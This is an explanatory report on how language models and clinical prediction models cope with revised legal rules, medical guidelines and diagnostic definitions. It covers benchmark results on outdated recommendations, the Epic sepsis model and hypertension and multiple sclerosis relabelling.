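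The German outcome scores also understate the problem, because lucky guesses raise them. Without retrieval, ChatGPT-5.2 got full marks for the version of the statute in 35 percent of its answers about a single older provision, Claude Opus 4.5 in 15 percent and DeepSeek V3.2 in 12 percent. These figures are much closer to the Chinese results, although refusals account for some of the low scores.

There may be a real difference as well. The Code replaced nine laws in one day, and a great deal of writing since then must mention the "Civil Code" when discussing ordinary disputes about loans, leases and wills. A change to one section of a German statute attracts far less attention, so a model is less likely to use the new version.

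Another possible reason is that some current texts still include the old rule. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) gives the example of Germany's minimum numbers of operations for hospitals. The current text still lists the minimum for complex pancreatic surgery as 10 in 2022 and 2023 and 15 in 2024, so a model can find the earlier thresholds from that text alone. But this is a hospital regulation, and the current section 574b, for example, does not include its old wording, so this reason probably explains little of the gap. A direct test would pair each German amendment with two questions, one about events shortly before the change and one about events shortly after, and score both on which version the model applied.

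## Revised clinical guidelines

Clinical guidelines define who has a disease, who qualifies for treatment and what doctors should do. Doctors nearly always need the newest version, so there is seldom a choice between old and new rules like the one that caused so much trouble in the Chinese cases. Tests of models on clinical guidelines can therefore measure separately which version a model reproduces from its training data and what it does when given the new one.

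### Turning guideline histories into questions

Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, tested models' memory with a set of multiple-choice questions called TempoMed-Bench. They started with 23,195 papers that looked like guidelines from PubMed Central, a free archive of medical research. They used a model to pick out the real guidelines and search for earlier versions from the same organisation on the same topic. This produced 3,411 guideline histories, many with only one earlier version.

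To compare versions, Guan and colleagues needed the full text of every guideline in a history, which ruled out most of them. A model listed the recommendations that had changed, and a second model checked that the old and new versions concerned the same disease, patients and decision. This left 721 pairs. A model turned each pair into a question with five options:

- the recommendation in the newest guideline;
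- the recommendation in the older guideline;
- two plausible answers that match neither;
- "I don't know".

The old answers are real former recommendations. An earlier test, *Assessing and Mitigating Medical Knowledge Drift and Conflicts in Large Language Models* (2025), paired 195 current recommendations with outdated versions that the researchers had made up. A model is unlikely to have learned a made-up recommendation from old text, so choosing one is weak evidence of what the model remembers.

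One TempoMed question concerns a 45-year-old Korean woman who asks whether she is obese. She has a body mass index (BMI) of 24.2, an 87 cm waist, diabetes and a fatty liver. The Korean Society for the Study of Obesity's 2022 guideline defined adult obesity as a BMI of 25 or more, so she was not obese under that version. Under the 2024 guideline, doctors should confirm excess body fat with another measure, such as the waist, and then look for organ damage or metabolic problems regardless of BMI. According to the answer key, she has "clinical obesity" under the 2024 version. A model that knows only the old rule would choose the non-obese option.

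The answer key is debatable because the passage that Guan and colleagues quote requires the other measure "in addition to BMI", which could mean that her BMI must also reach 25. In that case, she isn't obese under either version. Since a model wrote all 721 questions, a few others probably have similar problems.

### Which version the models remember

Each question names the organisation and the year of its newest guideline. The models answered from their weights alone. Each question had three forms, to reduce the effect of the order and labels of the options. The table shows what five of the fourteen models chose, in percent.

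| Model | Current | Outdated | Neither | "I don't know" | Invalid answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.7 | 15.1 | 2.9 | 2.5 | 8.9 |
| MedGemma-4B | 60.1 | 25.0 | 14.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.9 | 25.3 | 14.0 | 5.6 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 46.3 | 17.9 | 10.6 | 25.2 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o | 45.0 | 7.6 | 1.7 | 36.7 | 9.1 |

The first column is misleading on its own because it penalises models for declining to answer. When GPT-4o chose one of the two real recommendations, it picked the current one 86 percent of the time, compared with 82 percent for GPT-5 and 68 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. GPT-4o comes last in the table mainly because it often declined to answer, which is safer for a patient than outdated advice. All these models are old, so we can infer little about current ones from these percentages.

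Guan and colleagues also grouped the answers by the year of the newest guideline. Accuracy declined roughly linearly as the guidelines became more recent. If the training cutoff were the whole explanation, accuracy would have stayed level up to the cutoff and then dropped. They suggest the decline occurs because training text contains more about older guidelines.

Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025), in *Facts Fade Fast*, found direct support for this explanation. They made 16,501 questions from reviews by Cochrane, an organisation that summarises medical evidence. The models' average scores were lower for every year after 2016 than for any year before, although their training text ran into 2023. The training text of one model, OLMo 2, is public, so Vladika and colleagues searched it for the title of every review. Titles of older reviews tended to appear more often.

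Cochrane had changed its verdict on 512 of their questions, and the eight models gave the outdated verdict 32 to 41 percent of the time. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because there were only three possible verdicts (supported, refuted or not enough information), so random guessing would pick the outdated one a third of the time.

The gradual decline in TempoMed-Bench scores doesn't mean that models have learned guidelines published after their cutoff. The benchmark averages only about 38 questions per year, so each year's score has a margin of error of around 15 points, enough to hide a moderate drop. A model's training data may also cover the clinical trials behind a revision that came out after its cutoff.

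Some questions also contain clues to the answer. In one, a radiotherapy department is planning electronic safety checklists that fill in values automatically and warn staff when a reading is out of range. The option from the newest guideline is the longest and the only one that mentions both features, so a careful reader could pick it without having seen any guideline.

Tests of medical knowledge also go out of date. In *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models*, Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on recent cancer guidelines and then gave it an older test. Its score rose from 63 to 82 percent on liver cancer, where the guideline had stayed the same. On lung cancer, where the guideline had changed a great deal, its score fell from 33 to 23 percent because the answer key still contained the old recommendations.

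### Older versions and search agents

Someone reviewing a treatment decision from 2022 needs that year's guideline. To test recall of older versions, Guan and colleagues changed only the year in each question. When the year is 2022 instead of 2024, the correct answer is that the Korean woman isn't obese. The models' accuracy fell to between 25 and 54 percent of what it had been on the current versions.

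The models often gave the new recommendation for a year in which the old one applied, an error known as recency bias. Guan and colleagues suspect that models lose older knowledge during training. The study design probably contributes too. The model that wrote the questions used the newest recommendation as the correct answer, so any clues in the case description point to the wrong option once the year changes.

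Another experiment asked models, for every year from 2000 to 2026, whether they agreed with the old recommendation and whether they agreed with the new one. GPT-5 switched from old to new at the right time in fewer than 4 percent of cases, and in 78 percent its answers followed no consistent pattern. The test is harsh, because if all 54 answers have to fit, a model that gets each one right 97 percent of the time would succeed in only about 19 percent of cases. The ideal pattern also requires the model to agree with the old recommendation in years before the older guideline existed.

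Search helped less than one might expect. Guan and colleagues connected two models to ToolUniverse, a collection of biomedical search tools, and to Biomni, a biomedical research agent. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The scores without tools are higher here than in the main test.

| Model and tools | Current version | Older version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 79.7 | 37.7 |
| GPT-5 with ToolUniverse | 85.3 | 51.9 |
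| GPT-5 with Biomni | 76.6 | 43.6 |
| GPT-4.1 alone | 78.1 | 27.4 |
| GPT-4.1 with ToolUniverse | 76.9 | 30.9 |
| GPT-4.1 with Biomni | 79.2 | 29.6 |

Even with the largest gain, 14 points, GPT-5 still answered almost half of the questions about older versions incorrectly. Guan and colleagues describe one failure on a question about follow-up after treatment for a rare tumour of the digestive tract. The agent found the right guideline along with other documents, and they attribute the failure to the conflict between these sources. Another possible cause is that the agent never read the relevant passage, since one of the lookups in their search record returned the guideline's abstract, which gives no follow-up schedule.

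### Care plans with the old or the new text

In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026) had seven Gemini models write care plans in their own words, as a doctor would, rather than choose from five options. The cases were based on *BMJ Best Practice*, a continuously updated reference work for doctors. Between December 2025 and September 2026, its publisher revised 283 of the US topics in the study, and 140 of those revisions changed the clinical advice. A model wrote 630 cases that depend on these changes.

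In one case, a 57-year-old man has mildly raised blood pressure and an 8.4 percent ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. Under the old advice, doctors started medication for such patients at a risk of 10 percent, so he would only have changed his diet and habits. The 2025 US guideline introduced a new risk calculator and lowered the threshold to 7.5 percent, so he now qualifies for medication.

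Without help, the models' plans followed the revised advice in 70.9 percent of cases on average. Web search raised this by 4.6 percentage points, and the full text of the revised topic by 15. Bergamaschi and colleagues explain that a single round of searching can miss a recent revision or return older pages. When given the superseded text, every model scored well below its unaided level, much as models did with outdated documents in Ahmed and colleagues' experiments.

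The revisions don't account for all of the unaided failures. On a larger set of 3,200 cases that did not focus on recent changes, the same models averaged about 77 percent. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the 630 cases were graded specifically on the revised point. Gemini models wrote the cases and graded the plans. Physicians had checked the grader, but on other cases.

*The Impact of Access to Clinical Guidelines on LLM‐Based Treatment Recommendations* supports the same conclusion for a much older model, GPT-4. A few days after the World Health Organization published its 2024 hepatitis B guideline, researchers gave the model five cases in which the old and new versions differ. Seven physicians rated its agreement with the new version at 51 percent without the guideline's text and 91 percent with it.

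About 14 percent of the Gemini models' plans did not follow the revised text even when it was in the prompt. Most tests mark such plans as wrong without distinguishing whether the model failed to notice the revision, misunderstood it or left part of it out.

### Three ways to judge an updated answer

In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) separated these failures with a benchmark called ChronoEvo. They started from Guan and colleagues' 3,411 histories but kept only pairs in which the later document directly revised the earlier one. They had both full texts for 379 pairs. GPT-5 extracted 1,849 changed recommendations, and 1,709 of them passed a second check, also by GPT-5.

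The changes fall into twelve kinds. The most common is a new recommendation (541), followed by changes to diagnosis (177), procedures (164), doses or schedules (152), and the strength or certainty of a recommendation (149). Others include new thresholds, wider or narrower patient groups, and recommendations that a panel removed or replaced.

A model can receive three levels of evidence:

- in the closed-book condition, only the clinical topic;
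- in the prior-only condition, the topic and the earlier recommendation with its year;
- in the full-evidence condition, the topic, the earlier recommendation and supporting passages from the revised guideline, with a request to update the recommendation.

The results below are for full evidence, where the model doesn't need to remember the revision or search for it. GPT-5 judged each answer on three yes-or-no measures. Recognition means the answer reflects the direction or meaning of the revision. Clinical correctness means the answer is consistent with the current recommendation. Full incorporation means the answer includes every clinically important part of the revision, such as the patients concerned, the dose, the threshold and the strength of the advice.

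A revision from Guan and colleagues' collection illustrates the difference. It concerns patients with rectal cancer who have a complete clinical response, meaning that no detectable tumour remains after the treatment that normally precedes surgery. Doctors can monitor these patients instead of operating, a strategy called watch-and-wait. In 2021, a group of Spanish cancer societies reserved the strategy for clinical trials and individually selected patients. In 2025, the group wrote that doctors should present it as an option to patients with a well-documented complete response, because outcomes are comparable to those of surgery.

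The table applies the three measures to four invented answers.

| Answer | Recognition | Clinically correct | Full incorporation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Reserve watch-and-wait for clinical trials." | No | No | No |
| "Offer watch-and-wait to everyone after the initial treatment." | Yes | No | No |
| "Watch-and-wait is an option after a complete response." | Yes | Yes | No |
| "Present watch-and-wait as an option to patients with a well-documented complete response." | Yes | Yes | Yes |

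The second answer could lead a patient who still has a tumour to skip surgery. The third leaves out that the response must be well documented and that doctors should raise the option. A strict judge might also call it clinically incorrect, since monitoring is safe only if the tumour has really gone.

### The gap between recognition and full incorporation

The table below shows six of the fourteen models that Zeng and colleagues tested. The first three columns of figures are percentages, and the gap is the difference in percentage points between recognition and full incorporation.

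| Model | Recognition | Clinically correct | Full incorporation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.4 | 74.0 | 50.7 | 36.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8 | 80.2 | 58.5 | 32.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 94.0 | 83.0 | 63.2 | 30.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 92.5 | 86.0 | 55.1 | 37.4 |
| MedGemma-27B | 94.1 | 82.6 | 60.4 | 33.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0 | 91.6 | 77.9 | 20.1 |

Some gap between recognising revisions and incorporating them fully is inevitable, because an answer can hardly incorporate a revision in full without recognising it. The main finding is the size of the gap. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in the test, recognised nearly every revision but left out or distorted some part of about one in five. Larger models did better on all three measures in most families, but the gap barely changed. It shrank by 1.5 points between Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B, which could be chance. MedGemma, which was specially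 trained on medical text, still had a gap.

A test of a different skill found a similar pattern. Tan, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence*, turned 32,155 recommendations into doctors' conversations with patients or colleagues. Eight models identified the recommendation behind a conversation 71 to 90 percent of the time, but followed it in their replies only 22 to 63 percent of the time. GPT-5 and the small model Llama-3-8B both identified 79 percent of the recommendations, but GPT-5 followed 63 percent and Llama-3-8B followed 22 percent.

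Part of the gap in ChronoEvo may come from the task. Models were prompted to give the new recommendation directly and concisely, but the grading required every clinically important component. A busy doctor given the same prompt might leave out some of the same details. The reference answer could also include details missing from the supplied passages, because the second check compared it with the whole guideline.

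The longer the updated recommendation, the less likely Qwen3-4B was to incorporate it fully. After adjustment for the kind of revision and other factors, an increase of one standard deviation in length roughly halved the odds of full incorporation. Models did better when the old and new recommendations used similar words, probably because they could keep most of the old text and change a little.

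### Replaced recommendations and leftover guidance

Qwen3-4B had the most trouble when a panel had replaced one recommendation with another. It recognised 94.5 percent of these revisions but fully incorporated only 41.1 percent. It did best on removals, with 72.0 percent fully incorporated. For a removal, the answer only has to drop the old advice, but for a replacement it also has to give the new advice in full.

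These figures are uncertain because they are based on only 73 replacements and 75 removals. Taken together, the differences among the twelve kinds of revision could be due to chance. When Zeng and colleagues compared the kinds in pairs, only replacements and removals differed significantly from each other.

They read the result for replacements as a sign that the model doesn't fully let go of the old guidance. Their other figures don't really support this. They also counted answers that wrongly kept clinically meaningful old content, and replacements did not stand out there. The kinds that did were:

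- changes in strength or certainty (10.7 percent of answers kept old content);
- wider patient groups (10.6 percent);
- narrower patient groups (9.2 percent);
- changes to procedures, once the analysis took account of length and similar factors.

The comparison was with additions, whose rate of 3.0 percent is easy to exceed because an addition leaves little old advice to keep. The pattern still makes sense. When a panel changes "doctors may consider" to "doctors should offer", or extends screening to people five years younger, most of the recommendation stays the same and the old version still reads well.

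Guideline panels choose the strength of each recommendation deliberately, so misstating it is a substantive error. They make a weak recommendation when the evidence is uncertain or when patients would reasonably want different things. *Risk of Guideline Overselling and Certainty Inflation in GPT-5 Responses* describes the concern that models turn such recommendations into definite advice. Patients who receive that advice might not learn that they have a choice.

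Leftover guidance accounts for at most about one in seven of the incomplete answers. It appeared in 5.9 percent of Qwen3-4B's answers, while 41.5 percent did not fully incorporate the revision. With the new text in the prompt, outdated guidance was a minor problem compared with leaving out parts of the revision or getting them wrong.

### A prompt that stressed the revised evidence

Zeng and colleagues tried to fix this by telling the model to prioritize the updated evidence over conflicting or outdated advice. They tested this instruction on Qwen3-4B with the same 1,709 revisions and no additional medical information. "Mixed" answers combine incompatible parts of the old and new recommendations.

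| Result | Standard prompt | Prompt stressing new evidence | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | 90.8% | 91.7% | +0.9 (could be chance) |
| Clinically correct | 80.2% | 82.6% | +2.4 |
| Full incorporation | 58.5% | 59.3% | +0.8 (could be chance) |
| Old content kept | 5.9% | 4.3% | −1.6 |
| Mixed old and new | 4.5% | 2.7% | −1.8 |

The prompt reduced leftover and mixed guidance and made about 40 more answers clinically correct, which is worth a few extra words. But it had no clear effect on full incorporation, and the gap stayed at 32 points.

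In the Chinese test, a short reminder about dates helped some models much more, probably because they had been applying the wrong version of the law. Qwen3-4B was already given the right version and seldom kept old content, so an instruction about priority could not help much. A prompt asking the model to list each patient group, threshold, dose and condition in the new recommendation would address omissions more directly, but Zeng and colleagues did not try one. They also tested the priority instruction on only one small model.

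### When an incomplete answer is dangerous

An incomplete answer may omit something vital or something minor, so two physicians judged 300 answers to find out how often the problem was serious. They did not see GPT-5's verdicts or, at first, each other's. Zeng and colleagues had added 50 of the answers to include more replacements and other selected kinds of revision.

After discussing their disagreements, the physicians found that 277 answers recognised the revision, 238 were clinically correct and 156 incorporated it fully. The gap between recognising the revision and fully incorporating it was 40.3 percentage points. It was 34.0 points when GPT-5 judged the same answers, mostly because GPT-5 counted more of them as fully incorporating the revision.

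Of the 144 incomplete answers, the physicians judged 61 clinically incorrect. The other figures follow by subtraction:

| | Clinically correct | Clinically incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully incorporated | 155 | 1 | 156 |
| Not fully incorporated | 83 | 61 | 144 |
| Total | 238 | 62 | 300 |

More than half of the incomplete answers were still consistent with current guidance, so calling them all failures would exaggerate the danger. But completeness is still useful to check, because almost every clinically incorrect answer was also incomplete, and answers that included the whole revision were very rarely wrong.

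Wrong answers that reflect the new guidance are the most worrying because they look up to date. Only 23 of the 300 answers failed to reflect the revision, so at least 38 of the 61 incorrect answers did reflect it. A safety check that tested only whether an answer reflects the new guideline would have passed all of those.

These numbers are not error rates for medical AI in general, because the sample deliberately overrepresented difficult revisions. The two physicians, an orthopaedic surgeon and a cardiac surgeon, also judged questions from many other specialties, and before their discussion they disagreed about clinical correctness in 14 percent of cases. Stronger models make fewer such errors. GPT-5 classified 8.4 percent of GPT-5.6 Sol's answers as clinically incorrect, compared with 19.8 percent of Qwen3-4B's.

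"Clinically incorrect" also covers a wide range of harm, which Bergamaschi and colleagues' four-point scale separates by severity. A minor deviation is safe but not ideal, a moderate one is clinically significant without an immediate risk of severe harm, and a major one could involve an unsafe dose or a missed emergency. In their 3,200 general cases, major deviations stayed below 1 percent for every model and setting. When Gemini 3.8 Flash received the relevant excerpt from the reference work, 3.8 percent of its plans still fell short, but only 0.2 percent were major deviations.

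Whether a deviation counts as minor or serious depends on who judges it. In one of these cases, a young woman has a brain inflammation that an ovarian tumour can trigger. The model planned the tests and treatment for the inflammation but left out the scan for a tumour. The grader counted this as a minor deviation, but some doctors would probably consider it more serious, since removing the tumour can be part of the treatment.

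Whether an omission does harm can also depend on the patient. Suppose an answer about the 57-year-old man gives the new 7.5 percent threshold but doesn't mention the new calculator. His risk is 8.1 percent on the old calculator and 8.4 on the new one, so he gets the medication either way and the omission does no harm. For someone whose risk is 7.2 percent on one calculator and 7.8 on the other, the same omission would determine whether they receive treatment.

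## Diagnostic criteria and classifiers trained on the old ones

The models that wrote care plans could use a revised guideline if someone put it in the prompt. Hospitals also run an older kind of AI, the classifier or prediction model, which takes no written instructions. It learns from the records of past patients, each labeled with whether the patient had a certain condition, and then estimates the chance that a new patient has it. The official definition reaches the model only through those labels. If a committee later redefines the condition, the correct answer changes for some of the same patients.

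### Changed patients and changed labels

Let X be what the model receives about a patient, such as age, weight and laboratory results. Let Y be 1 if the patient has the condition and 0 otherwise. The training data reflect the product of two probabilities:

P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y|X)

P(X) describes how common each kind of patient is, and P(Y|X) is the chance that a patient with data X has the condition. If a hospital opens a cancer ward, P(X) changes because more of the model's inputs come from a kind of patient that was rare in its training data. A new definition of the condition changes P(Y|X) and can leave P(X) unchanged.

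Until 2017, an untreated adult in the United States had hypertension if their blood pressure was at least 140 when the heart beats (the first number in a reading) or at least 90 between beats (the second). A new guideline then lowered these thresholds to 130 and 80. An untreated adult whose blood pressure stayed at 134/78 therefore went from not having hypertension to having it.

A drift monitor will miss this, and so will a new test on stored cases, because their labels also follow the old definition.

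### The hypertension threshold

Muntner, Carey and colleagues (2017), in *Potential U.S. Population Impact*, applied the older and newer definitions of hypertension to the same 9,623 adults from a national health survey, so the distribution of inputs, P(X), was the same for both. The share of US adults with hypertension was 31.9 percent under the older guideline and 45.6 percent under the new one.

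Suppose a program detects the old condition perfectly. Everyone who reaches 140/90 also reaches 130/80, so its alerts all remain correct. But it misses everyone in between. For 1,000 adults, the results under the new definition are:

| | Hypertension | No hypertension | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program raises an alert | 319 | 0 | 319 |
| Program raises no alert | 137 | 544 | 681 |
| Total | 456 | 544 | 1,000 |

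The program finds 319 of 456 cases, or 70 percent, though its overall accuracy is still 86 percent. A real program also makes errors under the old definition, and the new one would turn some of its false alarms into correct alerts, so its performance could drop by more or less than in this example.

The share of cases missed also depends on the population. *Blood Pressure Control and Cardiovascular Outcomes* reports that the new threshold raises the prevalence of hypertension in Korea from 30.4 to 49.2 percent, so a classifier that perfectly detects hypertension under the old threshold would find 62 percent of cases under the new one. In Iran, prevalence rises from 22.3 to 36.5 percent, according to *Prevalence, awareness, treatment, and control of hypertension*, so such a classifier would find 61 percent.

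By Muntner and colleagues' figures, the 2017 guideline recommended medication for 43 of the 137 people the program misses, and only changes in diet and habits for the other 94. This split may have shifted since 2025, when the rules for medication changed.

The 2025 American guideline kept the 2017 blood pressure criteria, as the American College of Cardiology's *New High Blood Pressure Guideline Emphasizes Prevention, Early Treatment* (2025) explains. Hypertension Canada lowered its threshold to 130/80 in its *Hypertension guideline* (2025). The two main European guidelines still use 140/90, according to *European Hypertension Guidelines*, and one of them classifies a reading of 134/78 as "elevated". A person with that reading therefore has hypertension under the American and Canadian guidelines but not under the European ones.

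A Berlin hospital that bought software trained on current US labels would have the opposite problem. The software could find every case, but if Berlin's patients resembled those in the US survey, 30 percent of its alerts (137 of 456) would be false.

### Sepsis and Epic's first model

Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to an infection, and early treatment saves lives. Until 2016, the international definition required a known or suspected infection and at least two signs of inflammation, such as a fever and a fast heartbeat. Patients whose organs were also failing had "severe sepsis". The 2016 definition, Sepsis-3, dropped the signs of inflammation and made organ dysfunction a requirement, as *Recent advances in the diagnosis and management of sepsis in pregnancy* describes.

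Lowering the hypertension threshold only added cases, but Sepsis-3 added some and removed others. The definition no longer covers patients with an infection, a fever, a fast heartbeat and healthy organs, but it now includes those with an infection, failing kidneys and only one sign of inflammation.

Sepsis-3 also had no common effective date. The hospital system Nebraska Medicine adopted it in November 2018, more than two years after publication, according to UNMC's *Changes coming in the care of patients with sepsis* (2018). Sepsis-3 never became the only definition in use, so which definition applies depends on the purpose as well as the date. US hospitals report the quality of their sepsis care under a Medicare measure called SEP-1, which still uses signs of inflammation, while the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) tracks sepsis with a third definition, the Adult Sepsis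 Event.

Epic Systems, which sells medical records software, released a sepsis prediction model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In 2021, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reported its performance in 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The main measure was AUROC, the probability that the model gives a random patient with sepsis a higher score than a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the result at Michigan was 0.63. The model missed 1,709 of 2,552 sepsis cases (67 percent), and about 12 percent of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

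Epic began work on a replacement model in February 2021, before the Michigan results came out, and released it in August 2022 with Sepsis-3 as the target. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (2022) quotes the company as saying that Sepsis-3 "didn't exist when we developed our first sepsis model". If so, hospitals that installed the original model in 2018 received one whose labels predated the current international definition.

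The move from the outdated definition to Sepsis-3 can't explain the poor result of 0.63, because the Michigan team didn't use Sepsis-3 either. They counted a stay as sepsis if it met the CDC's criteria, or if it had a diagnosis code for sepsis along with two signs of inflammation and one of organ dysfunction.

According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified sepsis cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened. Its model therefore learned to predict which cases clinicians would recognise, and when. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that the researchers and Epic differed over the onset and timing of sepsis.

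### How much the definition explains

Isolating the effect of a definition requires keeping the model and the patients the same. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) did this in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, using the second version of Epic's sepsis model at the Mass General Brigham hospitals in and around Boston. They recorded the model's scores for 198,494 hospital visits without showing them to clinicians, then compared the scores with three definitions of sepsis.

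| Definition | Visits with sepsis | AUROC | Average precision | Median hours from arrival to onset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | 2.9% | 0.89 | 0.24 | 4.1 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | 2.0% | 0.85 | 0.11 | 1.7 |
| SEP-1 | 1.2% | 0.94 | 0.16 | 5.8 |

Average precision is roughly the share of alerts that are correct, averaged over all alert thresholds. It tends to be lower for rarer conditions, whereas AUROC doesn't depend on how common a condition is.

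The hospitals had trained the model on Sepsis-3, yet its AUROC was highest for SEP-1, which relies on the older signs of inflammation. A mismatch between the training label and the test label therefore doesn't always lower the AUROC. Timing may be one reason, because only the model's scores from before the onset of sepsis count, and each definition puts the onset at a different moment. The AUROC was higher for definitions with a later typical onset, but three definitions are too few to establish a pattern.

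Timing had a much larger effect on Epic's first version. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, kept the definition fixed for 77,582 stays at Michigan and changed only which scores counted:

- with all scores up to discharge, AUROC was 0.87;
- with scores from before the patient met the sepsis criteria, it was 0.62;
- with scores from before the first sign of treatment as well, such as an order for antibiotics or a blood culture, it was 0.47, no better than guessing.

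The model's inputs included antibiotics, so part of its apparent skill came from identifying patients doctors were already treating. The drop was also partly because hospitals have less information about a patient early in a stay. A basic comparison model that didn't use doctors' orders also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51.

The accuracy of Epic's sepsis model also depends on the hospital. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared both versions on the same patients in four US health systems, using Sepsis-3 as the definition throughout. The first version's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found that it caught only 14.7 percent of Sepsis-3 cases in two Texas emergency departments. An earlier comparison of nine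 hospitals, summarised in the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, found worse results where sepsis, cancer and other illnesses were more common, which is mainly a difference in P(X).

In these studies, AUROC varied by up to 0.09 with the definition, 0.19 with the hospital, and 0.40 with which of the model's scores were counted. The comparison is rough because the studies used different patients and two versions of the model, but it suggests that the official definition was a minor cause of the first version's poor results, and that timing and the use of treatment as an input mattered more.

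The second version did better in all four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, with AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92. But Epic also switched to a more flexible type of model and had each health system train it on local patients, so the improvement doesn't show how much the new label contributed. Measuring that would require training the same model twice on the same patients, once with each label.

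Some hospitals also keep using an old model after a better one is released. In August 2025, nine years after Sepsis-3 was published, Epic told Wong and colleagues that 95 organisations were using its new sepsis model and more than 100 were still using the original.

### The 2024 criteria for multiple sclerosis

A more recent revision changed the McDonald criteria, which doctors use to diagnose multiple sclerosis, a disease in which the immune system damages the brain, spinal cord and optic nerves. The 2017 version required damage in at least two of four regions of the brain and spinal cord (dissemination in space). It also required evidence that damage had occurred at different times (dissemination in time), such as a new lesion on a later scan. Certain antibodies in the spinal fluid (oligoclonal bands) could substitute for the evidence about time.

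*Performance of the 2024 McDonald Criteria in Patients Under Evaluation* lists the main changes in the 2024 version. Among them are:

- the optic nerve counts as a fifth region;
- evidence about time is no longer necessary if at least four regions show damage;
- two newer signs on MRI scans can support the diagnosis;
- another spinal fluid test, for kappa free light chains, can replace the one for oligoclonal bands;
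- people without typical symptoms can receive the diagnosis, including some whose scans show the damage by chance.

A patient with an inflamed optic nerve, one lesion next to the fluid-filled spaces of the brain, and oligoclonal bands does not meet the 2017 criteria for multiple sclerosis, because only one of the two affected regions counts. The same patient meets the 2024 criteria, under which both regions count and the bands support the diagnosis.

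A German hospital applied the 2017 and 2024 McDonald criteria for multiple sclerosis to 215 adults who had either a first episode of symptoms or suspicious findings on a scan. According to *Applying the 2024-revised McDonald criteria for multiple sclerosis using conventional diagnostic tools*, 181 met the 2017 criteria and 201 met the 2024 criteria. Of the 20 additional diagnoses, 11 were based on optic nerve findings and 7 were in people with findings on a scan but no symptoms.

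A perfect detector of the disease as defined in 2017 would find 181 of the 201 patients, or 90 percent, assuming that everyone who met the old criteria also met the new ones. The loss is smaller than for hypertension, but the missed patients may be especially hard for an existing classifier to find. If its inputs include no test of the optic nerve, it cannot identify most of them. If its inputs include symptoms, it has probably learned that patients without symptoms are unlikely to have the disease. The loss could also be larger at hospitals that look systematically for the new MRI signs, which the German hospital did not do.

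According to the review *Degenerative Cervical Myelopathy Diagnosis and Its Differentiation from Neurological Mimics*, much of the literature still followed the 2017 criteria in December 2025, so language models probably also know those criteria better than the newer ones.

### Relabelling and retraining

The most thorough remedy is to relabel old records under the new definition and retrain the model. This requires records that contain the information the new definition uses. A program can easily relabel blood pressure readings by comparing each one with 130/80, but it can't relabel records that contain only "hypertension: no", because a patient with 134/78 and one with 115/70 would both have that entry.

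Mass General Brigham's hospitals keep their sepsis definitions as database queries, which Dutta and colleagues checked against 35 randomly chosen patient records. To train the second version of Epic's sepsis model, they labelled about 250,000 visits from the first five months of 2023. With this setup, much of the work of adopting a revised definition is rewriting and rerunning the query. The hospitals may soon have a reason to do so, since a revision of the Adult Sepsis Event is under consideration.

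However, the query only approximates the definition. Sepsis-3 requires an infection, which the usual query infers from orders for cultures and antibiotics. As Wong and colleagues point out, this misses patients with sepsis who were not treated for it. A model trained on these labels learns to classify such patients as not having sepsis, whichever definition the hospital has adopted.

The main obstacle to relabeling old multiple sclerosis records is missing tests. In the German study, a test of how quickly the brain responds to images found 89 percent of the optic nerve lesions. If a hospital didn't routinely perform this test, many of its old records can't show whether the patient meets the new criteria. Treating a missing test as a negative result would carry some of the old errors into the new labels.

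### Recalibration

Recalibration takes less work than retraining because it leaves the model unchanged and adjusts only how users convert its scores into probabilities or alerts. It still needs patients labeled under the new definition, but usually far fewer.

A simple version adjusts for the new prevalence. In Muntner and colleagues' data, the odds of hypertension rose from 0.319/0.681, or 0.47, to 0.456/0.544, or 0.84. The ratio is 1.79, so the adjustment multiplies the odds in every estimate by 1.79:

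| Patient | Old estimate | Adjusted estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Young man with few risk factors | 10% | 17% |
| Middle-aged woman | 30% | 43% |
| Older man with several risk factors | 60% | 73% |

This adjustment is right if the new cases resemble the old ones, but a lower threshold adds people who differ from the earlier cases. In the Iranian study, the newly diagnosed were mainly young men with few risk factors. A model that relies on age and weight gives such men low scores, and the adjustment raises their estimates the least.

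Changing the alert threshold has the same limit, because it doesn't change how the model ranks patients. If the model gives a 60-year-old with 125/75 a higher score than a 30-year-old with 134/78, any threshold that catches the younger patient also produces a false alarm for the older one.

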